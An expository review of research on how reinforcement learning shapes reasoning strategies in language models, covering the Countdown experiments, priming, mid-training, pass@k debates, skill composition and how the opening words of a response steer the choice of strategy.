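Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles. Training ran for 250 steps, and each model made four attempts at each puzzle. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a correct format earned a small bonus. Both models began with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

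GPT-4o-mini counted how often verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining appeared in the responses. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over twenty times as many parameters as Qwen. The larger Llama generally showed more of the behaviours than the smaller one, but still backtracked little. Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama-3.2-3B showed few of the behaviours at any stage.

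The two models also differ in their pretraining text, so this comparison can't establish that the behaviours caused the improvement. The counts can also miss verification. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was probably still comparing each result with the target, but without writing the words that are counted as verification.

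### Priming with examples

To test for a causal effect, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solve 1,200 puzzles in five ways, with instructions to use only certain behaviours each time. One set of solutions used only backtracking. Three sets each paired backtracking with one other behaviour (verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining), and the last used all four. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 solutions from one set before repeating the reinforcement learning.

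With priming, Llama improved substantially and could match or exceed Qwen. Gandhi and colleagues made two control sets to test whether priming had merely taught it to write more before answering, since every extra token gives the network another forward pass. One set had empty chains of thought, and the other had placeholder tokens matching the length of the solutions with all four behaviours. After priming with either control, Llama reached only about 30–35%, roughly what it had achieved without priming.

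Another set contained only wrong solutions that still showed all four behaviours. Llama did as well after priming with these as after priming with correct solutions. A wrong solution can still demonstrate a useful procedure, for example by correctly working back from 32 to 8 and then making a mistake in the last subtraction. Reinforcement learning can later favour attempts that avoid such mistakes, provided the model makes attempts that use the procedure.

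A sceptic could point out that Kambhampati's group also trained models on records of the wrong maze searches and still got correct paths. The placeholder control shows that not just any text will do, but it doesn't show that these four behaviours are what matters, because placeholder tokens also contain no arithmetic. A better control would have been solutions of the same length with no backtracking, verification, subgoals or backward steps.

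Examples can also take strategies away. Priming with empty chains of thought made Qwen stop exploring the behaviours it had shown before. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with ordinary worked solutions. Mistral-Small-24B was fine-tuned on about 15,000 short solutions to mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose quickly, but after reinforcement learning it was less accurate than a copy that had skipped the fine-tuning, and it verified and backtracked less. These declines were larger with more fine-tuning. The solutions were of high quality, so a good solution is not necessarily a good example of how to search for one.

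### What happened to backward chaining

When Llama was primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased its backtracking and verification but reduced its backward chaining and subgoal setting. When it was primed with only backtracking and backward chaining, the backward chaining persisted.

The puzzles themselves may explain the decline. Half of them seem to have had only three starting numbers, which leaves a forward search as few as 27 sequences to try, compared with at least 513 in the earlier puzzle with four numbers. A model can work through many of these in one response if it checks each result and moves on when one fails. Backward steps make the response longer but add little to the chance of success. On a problem like the star graph, where the backward direction involves no choices, the same training might well have favoured backward chaining instead. Gandhi and colleagues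 also expect that which behaviours are useful will depend on the task.

Backward chaining may have persisted in the other case without helping, since a model with only two behaviours has fewer ways to replace one of them, and training can leave a harmless behaviour in place. Every priming set included backtracking, so the experiments don't show what backward chaining can do by itself. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that backtracking and verification were the most critical behaviours in Countdown.

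Llama's large gains are therefore mainly evidence for those two. The finding about backward chaining is only that a thousand examples were enough to make a small model write it, and that reinforcement learning then reduced it when the model had other behaviours that worked better.

### What mathematical text leaves out

To examine how often models see such examples in pretraining, Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger model than the Qwen in their own experiments, to search for the four behaviours in 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Even in these collections, behaviours such as backtracking and verification were infrequent.

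Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, offer an explanation. They argue that a published solution to a hard problem leaves out the search that produced it. In their notation, the real process is

*q* → *z*₁ → … → *z*_K → (*s*₁, …, *s*_n, *a*),

where *q* is the question, the *z*'s are the solver's thoughts, the *s*'s are the steps of the written solution and *a* is the answer. Readers, and models in pretraining, see only *q*, the *s*'s and *a*. Xiang and colleagues call the missing part the meta chain of thought.

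Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of a finite set of points, no three of which lie on one line. It turns about that point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The task is to show that, from a suitable start, every point becomes the pivot infinitely often. The solution begins with a line that has roughly half of the points on each side and keeps this division as it turns. Through any other point there is a line that divides the set in the same way. The turning line eventually becomes parallel to that line, and the two must then coincide, so the turning line has reached that point.

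The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced mathematics, yet Xiang and colleagues report that only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. The opening step is difficult because it makes sense only to someone who already knows the rest. A solver could find it by working backwards: to be sure that the line reaches a given point, they need something that forces two parallel lines to coincide, and an equal division of the points does this. The published solution omits this reasoning, just as the Greek style of proof leaves out where its opening square came from. It also omits failed attempts. Many contestants tried an approach based on the outline of the set of points, but Xiang and colleagues found little discussion of why it doesn't work.

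They don't extend the argument to easy problems, since a textbook solution in school algebra usually does show the steps a person would take to find the answer. As evidence for the argument, they compare the lengths of solutions that models and people wrote to competition problems. Most models wrote about as much as people at every level of difficulty. OpenAI's o1 models, an early family of reasoning models, wrote about as much as people on the easiest problems but far more on hard ones, where they were also much more accurate than the other models. This fits the idea that o1 had learned to write out the missing thoughts, although length alone doesn't show what purpose the extra text served.

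The argument also implies only that backward reasoning is rare in pretraining text, not absent. A pattern found in one document in ten thousand would appear in 100,000 documents out of a billion.

### Enriching the text before reinforcement learning

Gandhi and colleagues next tried to supply the behaviours through pretraining. They made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from documents that showed the four behaviours and one from documents that showed almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a train of thought and an answer. They continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, then trained it on Countdown as before. Llama performed about as well as Qwen and kept showing the behaviours throughout training when its pretraining set contained them, but improved little and behaved much like the original Llama when the set had almost none.

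This is better evidence than the priming experiments. The text was not about Countdown, so Llama had to transfer the behaviours to a new task. The control set also contained written reasoning, which the placeholder control lacked. However, the researchers instructed Qwen-2.5-32B to include the target behaviours when it rewrote the rich documents. The result therefore shows the effect of deliberately enriched text, and filtering ordinary web pages might achieve less. The rich set also combined all four behaviours, so the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of backward chaining.

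In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the same contrast between Llama and Qwen at a much larger scale. They used mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. During this stage, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on text chosen for a purpose. They tested the models on mathematics problems ranging from school to competition level.

Researchers found that some of Llama's difficulties were more basic than a lack of strategies. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama-3.2-3B, it typically began its response with an answer box and then repeated itself until it reached its length limit. To see which text would help, they trained copies of the model on 20 billion tokens of different material. Mathematical web pages from the MegaMath-Web-Pro collection greatly improved the results of reinforcement learning. Pages from a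 version of FineMath barely helped, and the repetition continued. Both collections consist of mathematics, so the amount of mathematics can't have been the deciding factor.

Wang and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and worked answers. Training on short answers worked no better than training on web text alone, at least until the researchers added a little instruction-following data. Long answers, which can include reflection and backtracking, improved results significantly. They also made reinforcement learning unstable, with accuracy dropping suddenly and responses growing uncontrollably long. Raising the maximum response length in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, largely solved this problem.

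The final recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, followed by 20 billion tokens that included long answers, short answers or both. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on long answers performed as well as Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two versions were slightly behind. In a separate experiment, a copy trained on 100 billion tokens of mid-training text scored about the same on ordinary tests as one trained on 70 billion, but it improved more with reinforcement learning. Test scores don't always reflect everything a model has gained from earlier training.

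Both studies found that training on text before reinforcement learning can close the gap between Llama and Qwen. But OctoThinker used about 26,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues, and changed the text's quality, format and subject matter as well as its strategies. It is therefore good evidence that mid-training matters, but only weak evidence about any particular strategy.

### How much exposure is enough

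Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data Llama and Qwen were pretrained on. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem is built from a network of quantities connected by arithmetic operations, and problems with more operations are harder. The same network can be used for a problem about animals in a zoo or teachers in schools. A program checks every step of the model's solution as well as the answer.

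In one experiment, the pretraining text included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but any school problems in it had only two. Reinforcement learning then used both subjects equally, at all levels of difficulty. When school problems made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the model failed to learn longer school problems. When they made up 1%, it learned to solve school problems with as many as 20 operations. So the model needed some familiarity with school problems from pretraining, but it didn't need to see long ones at that stage.

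The threshold varies between experiments. Even 1% of this text is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice with two-step problems. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, without any school problems in reinforcement learning, because those in pretraining covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations. A few complete examples can apparently replace many simple ones. Similarly, a modest number of complete backward solutions might teach working backwards better than extensive practice in subtraction and division.

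Zhang and colleagues also compared ways to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. They counted each reinforcement learning problem as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training, since the model writes six attempts at it and then learns from them. The pretraining problems had up to 10 operations, and both later stages mostly used problems with 11 to 14. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

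The best way to divide computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the goal. For problems only slightly harder than those in pretraining, the model was most often right on its first attempt when a fifth of the computation went to reinforcement learning. For the hardest problems, giving reinforcement learning four fifths worked better. With a much larger budget, reinforcement learning alone solved the most of these hard problems when the model had 128 attempts at each, but a mixture was still better for single attempts. Mid-training therefore prepared the model efficiently but was not always necessary.

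These experiments varied the length and subject of the problems but not the direction of reasoning. The worked solutions calculate each quantity from earlier ones. Even when a problem asks for an unknown starting quantity, the example solution represents it as *x* and works forward to the equation 2*x* + 18 = 22. We therefore can't infer from the 1% figure how many backward solutions a model needs.

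### Separate skills and complete examples

A model might have all the skills that working backwards requires but never combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

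Qu taught three small models both operations separately, until they performed each almost perfectly. Qu also trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded an attempt only if every step was correct. The table shows how often a single attempt at a new problem succeeded before and after reinforcement learning.

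| | No combined examples | 100 combined examples | 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |

Without combined examples, the two Qwen models never solved any of the test problems, before or after reinforcement learning. Gemma did improve. Qu found in its training records that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the improvement.

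Qu also trained copies of the model on only the first operation, then on 300 examples that combined both operations. Before reinforcement learning, these copies almost always failed when asked to perform the second operation alone, because they had learned it only as part of a longer solution. After reinforcement learning, they solved between 17% and 40% of the problems. Testing a model on separate skills can therefore both overestimate and underestimate what it will learn to do.

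If the same holds for backward reasoning, a model that can subtract and divide may still need to see backward solutions or stumble on one by chance. However, the task is artificial and the models are small.

### Other model families

Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. Results from other models support part of this argument. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models from several families on school and competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. They used GPT-4o to label behaviours in the models' responses to olympiad problems. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B showed the behaviours from the beginning and changed little during training, while Mistral-7B started with few of them and acquired few more.

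In Mistral-Small-24B, by contrast, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50% without any priming, and average accuracy on six tests rose from 27.6% to 49.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, a relative of the model that did badly at Countdown, came to use verification and systematic trying of cases three to four times as often.

Reinforcement learning can therefore develop a behaviour that a model rarely shows beforehand. The model may still have to show it occasionally, though Gemma's six solved problems suggest that a few instances may be enough.

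These results again concern backtracking and verification. Zeng and colleagues used Gandhi and colleagues' list of behaviours but replaced backward chaining, which they considered irrelevant to their task, with trying cases. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026), a later study of reinforcement learning, uses the same revised list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested direction by giving some models only forward solutions and others only backward ones.

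## Whether reinforcement learning adds strategies or selects among those already learned

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic problems, using only forward solutions for some copies, only backward solutions for others, and a mixture for the rest. They then trained all the copies with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The copies trained on both directions learned to match the direction to the problem and solved nearly every problem, while the others never made up for the direction they lacked. Other experiments have found that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the starting model almost never writes, but these mostly combine steps it had already learned.

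### An arithmetic problem in both directions

The arithmetic uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 10. If a result falls outside this range, the solver adds or subtracts 11 until it is back inside, so 7 + 8 = 4 and 2 − 3 = 10. A solver can undo multiplication without using fractions. For example, 4 × 3 = 12 = 1, so multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4. Each problem replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols and supplies a key, which makes it harder for the model to rely on familiar sums.

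In one evaluation problem, the solver starts from 7, adds 3, adds 10 and multiplies by 4, all modulo 11. The forward solution applies these steps in order and gets 10, then 9, then 3. The backward solution starts with the unknown result, *x*, and undoes the steps from last to first. Undoing the multiplication gives 3*x*, and undoing the additions gives 3*x* − 10 − 3. This must equal the starting number, 7, so 3*x* = 20 = 9 and *x* = 3.

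An inversion problem is easier to solve backwards. For example, in arithmetic modulo 11, someone adds 3 to an unknown number, then adds 1, and gets 3. Working backwards, 3 − 1 = 2 and 2 − 3 = 10, so the unknown number was 10. Working forwards requires carrying *x* through both steps, which gives *x* + 4 = 3 and the same answer.

Either direction can therefore solve either type of problem, but in the unsuitable direction the demonstrations build one long expression and then simplify it in a single line. With nine steps, that line requires a lot of unwritten calculation. Simplifying after every step would avoid this difficulty, so some of that direction's weakness may come from how the researchers wrote the examples.

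### Selection and improvement

Fine-tuning used 2,048 worked examples with two to five steps. On new problems of the same length, the forward-only model then solved about 100% of evaluation problems and 60–65% of inversion problems. The backward-only model solved about 100% of inversion problems and 55–60% of evaluation problems. Each model therefore scored about 80% overall. The model trained on both directions did too, because it chose a direction at random and so chose the worse one half the time.

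The models then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. Overall accuracy on these levelled off at about 60% for the forward-only model and 50% for the backward-only model, while the mixed model reached at least 95%. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems, including a comparison in which reinforcement learning used only short problems.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
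|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-only, evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward-only, inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward-only, evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward-only, inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Mixed, evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Mixed, inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

There are eleven possible answers, so a guess is right about 9% of the time. On long problems of the unsuitable type, the single-direction models did little better than that, and reinforcement learning didn't help. They still earned some rewards, because each problem got eight attempts and eight guesses have a 53% chance of including a correct one. But rewards for lucky guesses carry very little information about which method to use.

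The backward-only model's rise from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems is strategy improvement, since the model used the same method throughout and became more reliable at it. The improvement required harder problems, and training on short ones made the model worse. The mixed model's rise from 64.3% to 91.5% on evaluation problems is mostly strategy selection. It could already work forwards through long problems and only had to learn when to do so, which short problems were enough to teach. Short problems barely helped it with inversion, because its backward solutions were still unreliable on long problems. When training used the longer problems, selection took about 40 training steps, and accuracy continued to rise well after that.

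### Why counts of a strategy can mislead

A strategy can also become more common because the training problems favour it, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call amplification. They trained the mixed model on sets in which 50%, 75% or 90% of the problems were evaluation problems. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all three cases, and the share of forward solutions closely matched the share of evaluation problems.

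With the most uneven set, backward solutions fell from about half of the total to a tenth. The model could still work backwards when a problem required it, but few problems did. The decline of backward chaining in Gandhi and colleagues' number puzzles may have a similar explanation, so it doesn't show that their model lost the ability.

### Limits of the arithmetic experiment

The main results also held in arithmetic with 13 numbers, and the mixed model learned to solve problems with up to 15 steps. However, the task is simpler than most backward chaining. Each problem lists the operations in order, so a backward solver only has to undo them, without working out which operation could have come last. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that solving an inversion problem backwards amounts to solving an evaluation problem forwards with the inverse operations.

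The starting model had probably seen many equations solved by undoing operations, so it is a little surprising that the forward-only copies never recovered this method. Fine-tuning on the same 2,048 examples up to 20 times may have made the method very rare. If so, the experiment shows how hard it is for reinforcement learning to bring back a strategy that fine-tuning has suppressed, which is slightly different from inventing one.

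The training method also favoured small changes. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model moved away from its starting behaviour. In its simplest form, switching entirely to a type of solution that the starting model writes with probability *q* costs

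β × log(1/*q*),

where β sets the strength of the penalty, in this case 0.05. If the starting model writes a backward solution once in 10,000 attempts, the cost is 0.46, or nearly half the reward for a correct answer. That is still worth paying for a model that would otherwise guess, so the penalty alone wouldn't rule out the switch. The greater problem is that the model would hardly ever write a backward solution for training to reward.

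Training lasted at most 1,000 steps. The researchers tried a higher learning rate, a stronger penalty and 16 attempts per problem instead of eight, but none of these raised a single-direction model above 60%. They didn't try removing the penalty or training for much longer, the changes most likely to help a model find something new.

### Counting successes over many attempts

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can in some sense solve it, but its average accuracy barely reflects this. Researchers therefore use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

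Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@*k*. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt, and after training it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%, but its pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 60%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt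 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess correctly, so the researchers read the starting model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, those with an average accuracy below 5%. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. They also found that the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they tested this on only two problems.

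Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write. By contrast, distillation, or fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@*k* for any number of attempts. This result fits the view that models learn strategies from examples.

Zhang and colleagues think the choice of problems explains much of the disagreement. In their experiments with artificial word problems, reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of the lengths practised in pretraining, where pass@128 was already close to its maximum. When they trained on slightly longer problems, just beyond what the models could do reliably (a range they call the "edge of competence"), pass@128 rose on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems far beyond this range gave no such gain, much as Ran-Milo and colleagues' transformer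 learned nothing useful without some easy problems.

Pass@*k* is also a poor measure of how well a model chooses. Before reinforcement learning, the mixed arithmetic model picked a direction at random, so all eight of its attempts would go the wrong way on only one problem in 256. With enough attempts, the model would seem to have little left to learn, even though learning to choose was most of what it needed.

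### New combinations of familiar skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of functions that each change a string of letters. The model learned to combine them after reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, but not after reinforcement learning on single functions. After training on pairs, it could also apply longer sequences than it had practised. The ability transferred to a different task in which the model had learned only the separate skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@*k* studies find no new abilities because they use tasks on which the starting model already does well when given many attempts.

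*OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed two together. The training set deliberately excluded such problems, so the result matches what Yuan and colleagues found for single functions, despite the apparent disagreement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

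The effect also appears in larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins mathematics problems so that each answer is needed to solve the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy when trained on pairs, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

The conflicting result from Krishnamurthy and colleagues is harder to reconcile with these. Their model improved on problems with three to five parts only if its fine-tuning examples had included two-part problems. This may be because their reinforcement learning started with three-part problems, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained on two-part ones. A model that had never combined anything may have needed some two-part problems to get its first rewards.

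Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied how models combine skills in the number puzzle Countdown. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised and write expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle with expressions nested mostly on the right.

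The earlier solution, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, is nested on the left. Its mirror image, 4 × (3 + (30 − 25)), is the same calculation nested on the right. To write the second version from left to right, a model has to choose the last operation, multiplying by 4, before it writes anything inside the brackets. The first backward step from 32 provides that operation. This could be why right-nested expressions are harder, although a model can also find the solution first and write the expression afterwards.

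### Shortcuts that the starting model never wrote

The strongest evidence against pure selection comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a transformer from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. For example, the rules might let it replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The pretraining data contained only single replacements and their inverses. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter and received a reward for reaching the right one. On harder problems, making one replacement at a time would have exceeded the response limit of 256 tokens.

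The model learned to merge steps. Instead of turning "bae" into "bc" and then "a", it wrote "a" directly. It also learned to make two independent replacements at once. The starting model had solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. The reward didn't require the shortcuts to be valid, but most of them were.

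Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts produced far more invalid shortcuts than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning trained the model to copy everything in a successful attempt, including any mistakes, while reinforcement learning also made the model less likely to repeat steps common in failed attempts.

Two details help explain why other studies miss this effect. The shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single replacements at around 12,500. Training steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable, but 1,000 steps may be too few to see anything similar. Pretraining also had to include runs of consecutive shortening steps. A model that had seen as many shortening steps, but fewer in a row, didn't reliably develop shortcuts.

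Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first fine-tuned it on examples that removed one part of a circuit at a time. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to solve problems that were too long for this method. At four levels of these problems, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts, and every successful solution used at least one valid shortcut. The fine-tuned model had rarely solved such problems even in 1,024 attempts. Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly included Boolean algebra, so the model may have already learned some of these shortcuts. The transformer trained from scratch is better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new ones.

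### Puzzles that need undemonstrated combinations

In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in ordinary English. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch to work out which floor of a tower each person lives on. The clues name people or describe them, for example as "Ava's best friend" or "the person on the highest floor". Worked solutions demonstrated both of these descriptions, but never the combination "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". The reinforcement-learning problems introduced this and other missing combinations.

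After studying the worked solutions, the model solved 87% of new puzzles with familiar references on a single attempt, but only 1.9% of similarly sized puzzles with the missing combinations. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on puzzles with the missing combinations to 24.5% with a single attempt, and from 12.8% to 73.5% with 16 attempts.

The starting model could therefore solve about one in eight of these puzzles within 16 attempts. It also made 16 attempts at each puzzle during training, so it received some rewards from the beginning. This looks more like making a rare success more frequent than learning a new method. Larger puzzles are better evidence of a new ability. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved no 12-person puzzles in 65,536 attempts. After training on puzzles with up to 11 people, it solved 5.6% of the 12-person puzzles in one attempt and 35.9% within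 16.

Low starting accuracy was also a poor predictor of accuracy after reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues compared six versions of the model that had been trained on the worked solutions for different lengths of time or at different learning rates. The version with the highest initial accuracy on the missing combinations, 2.1%, had the lowest accuracy after reinforcement learning, 12.2%.

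### Longer training

Liu and colleagues report in *ProRL* that prolonged training can uncover reasoning strategies that the starting model can't reach. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model continued to improve in both pass@1 and pass@*k* over more than 3,000 training steps.

This model is the same size as the one in the arithmetic experiment, so size alone can't explain the different conclusions. NVIDIA's method also periodically resets the model that the penalty uses for comparison, which lets the trained model move further from where it began than a fixed comparison model would.

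NVIDIA also found that the trained model's responses shared fewer word sequences with pretraining text. This is only weak evidence of new strategies, because a model can describe a familiar method in new words. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the starting model at large *k*, and these results suggest it sometimes can.

### New strategies and new combinations

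Almost any strategy, including working backwards, looks like a combination of simpler steps if divided finely enough, so it is more useful to ask whether training changes how the model chooses its next step. A switch from forward to backward reasoning would be such a change. A model that follows a longer chain of clues, or merges two steps into one, may still choose its steps the same way as before.

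By this standard, most of the new abilities are new combinations. The floor puzzles need longer references, but the worked solutions had already shown the general method of ruling out floors clue by clue. The letter shortcuts compress a familiar sequence, much as physicists' practised rules merge several steps of a derivation. These new combinations are still gains, because they let a model solve problems it could not solve before.

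There is less evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model's method. *OMEGA* included problems that required a qualitatively different approach from the one in training, and accuracy on them stayed near zero in most settings. The arithmetic experiment tested for a change of direction and found none. Ran-Milo and colleagues' small transformer learned from rewards alone to follow a chain step by step, but it worked forwards. To test this properly, researchers could train a model from scratch on forward solutions only, give it star graphs of mixed depth, and see whether prolonged reinforcement learning ever produces a written backward trace.

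### When opening words decide the strategy

Even a model that has several strategies may choose poorly between them. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) studied small models distilled from DeepSeek's larger ones and trained on a mix of direct solutions and solutions full of checking and backtracking. When forced to begin their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", the models wrote long responses with backtracking, while "To" tended to lead to short, direct ones. Changing the opening altered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points and response length by a factor of up to 5.8.

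When the models were free to choose how to reason, they often chose poorly. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, one reasoned directly and answered 116. When it had to start with "Okay", it checked its work and got the right answer, 146. On questions about capital cities, long reasoning made the answers less accurate. A model that began with "The" correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece, but after "Okay" it reasoned its way to the wrong answer, Thessaloniki.

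The mixed arithmetic model also chose at random after fine-tuning, and it learned to match its choice to the problem only through reinforcement learning. A worked solution shows which strategy its author used but seldom why, so a model that learns only by imitation may learn to rely on whatever happens to accompany the choice. Nguyen and colleagues found that the neglected strategies were still available. When they made other small models start from a variety of likely opening words, the models recovered many of the solutions that repeated attempts had stopped finding.

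They used star graphs with two branches, written as systems of equations, to trace the problem to unexplained choices. When the training solutions ran forwards and started on the right branch without explanation, pass@1 improved with further training but pass@*k* eventually fell. The models became just as confident in wrong branches as in right ones, and reordering the equations could change which branch they chose. When the solutions ran backwards from the target, pass@*k* stayed almost perfect. The same contrast appeared when reinforcement learning followed each kind of fine-tuning.

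A third set of solutions ran forwards but began with a sentence explaining the choice of branch, and this also kept pass@*k* high. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the missing explanation causes the problem, not the direction of reasoning. But each explanation lists the variables that the target depends on, from the target back to the start of the branch. This is a backward trace, so these models also learned to work backwards before they calculated forwards.
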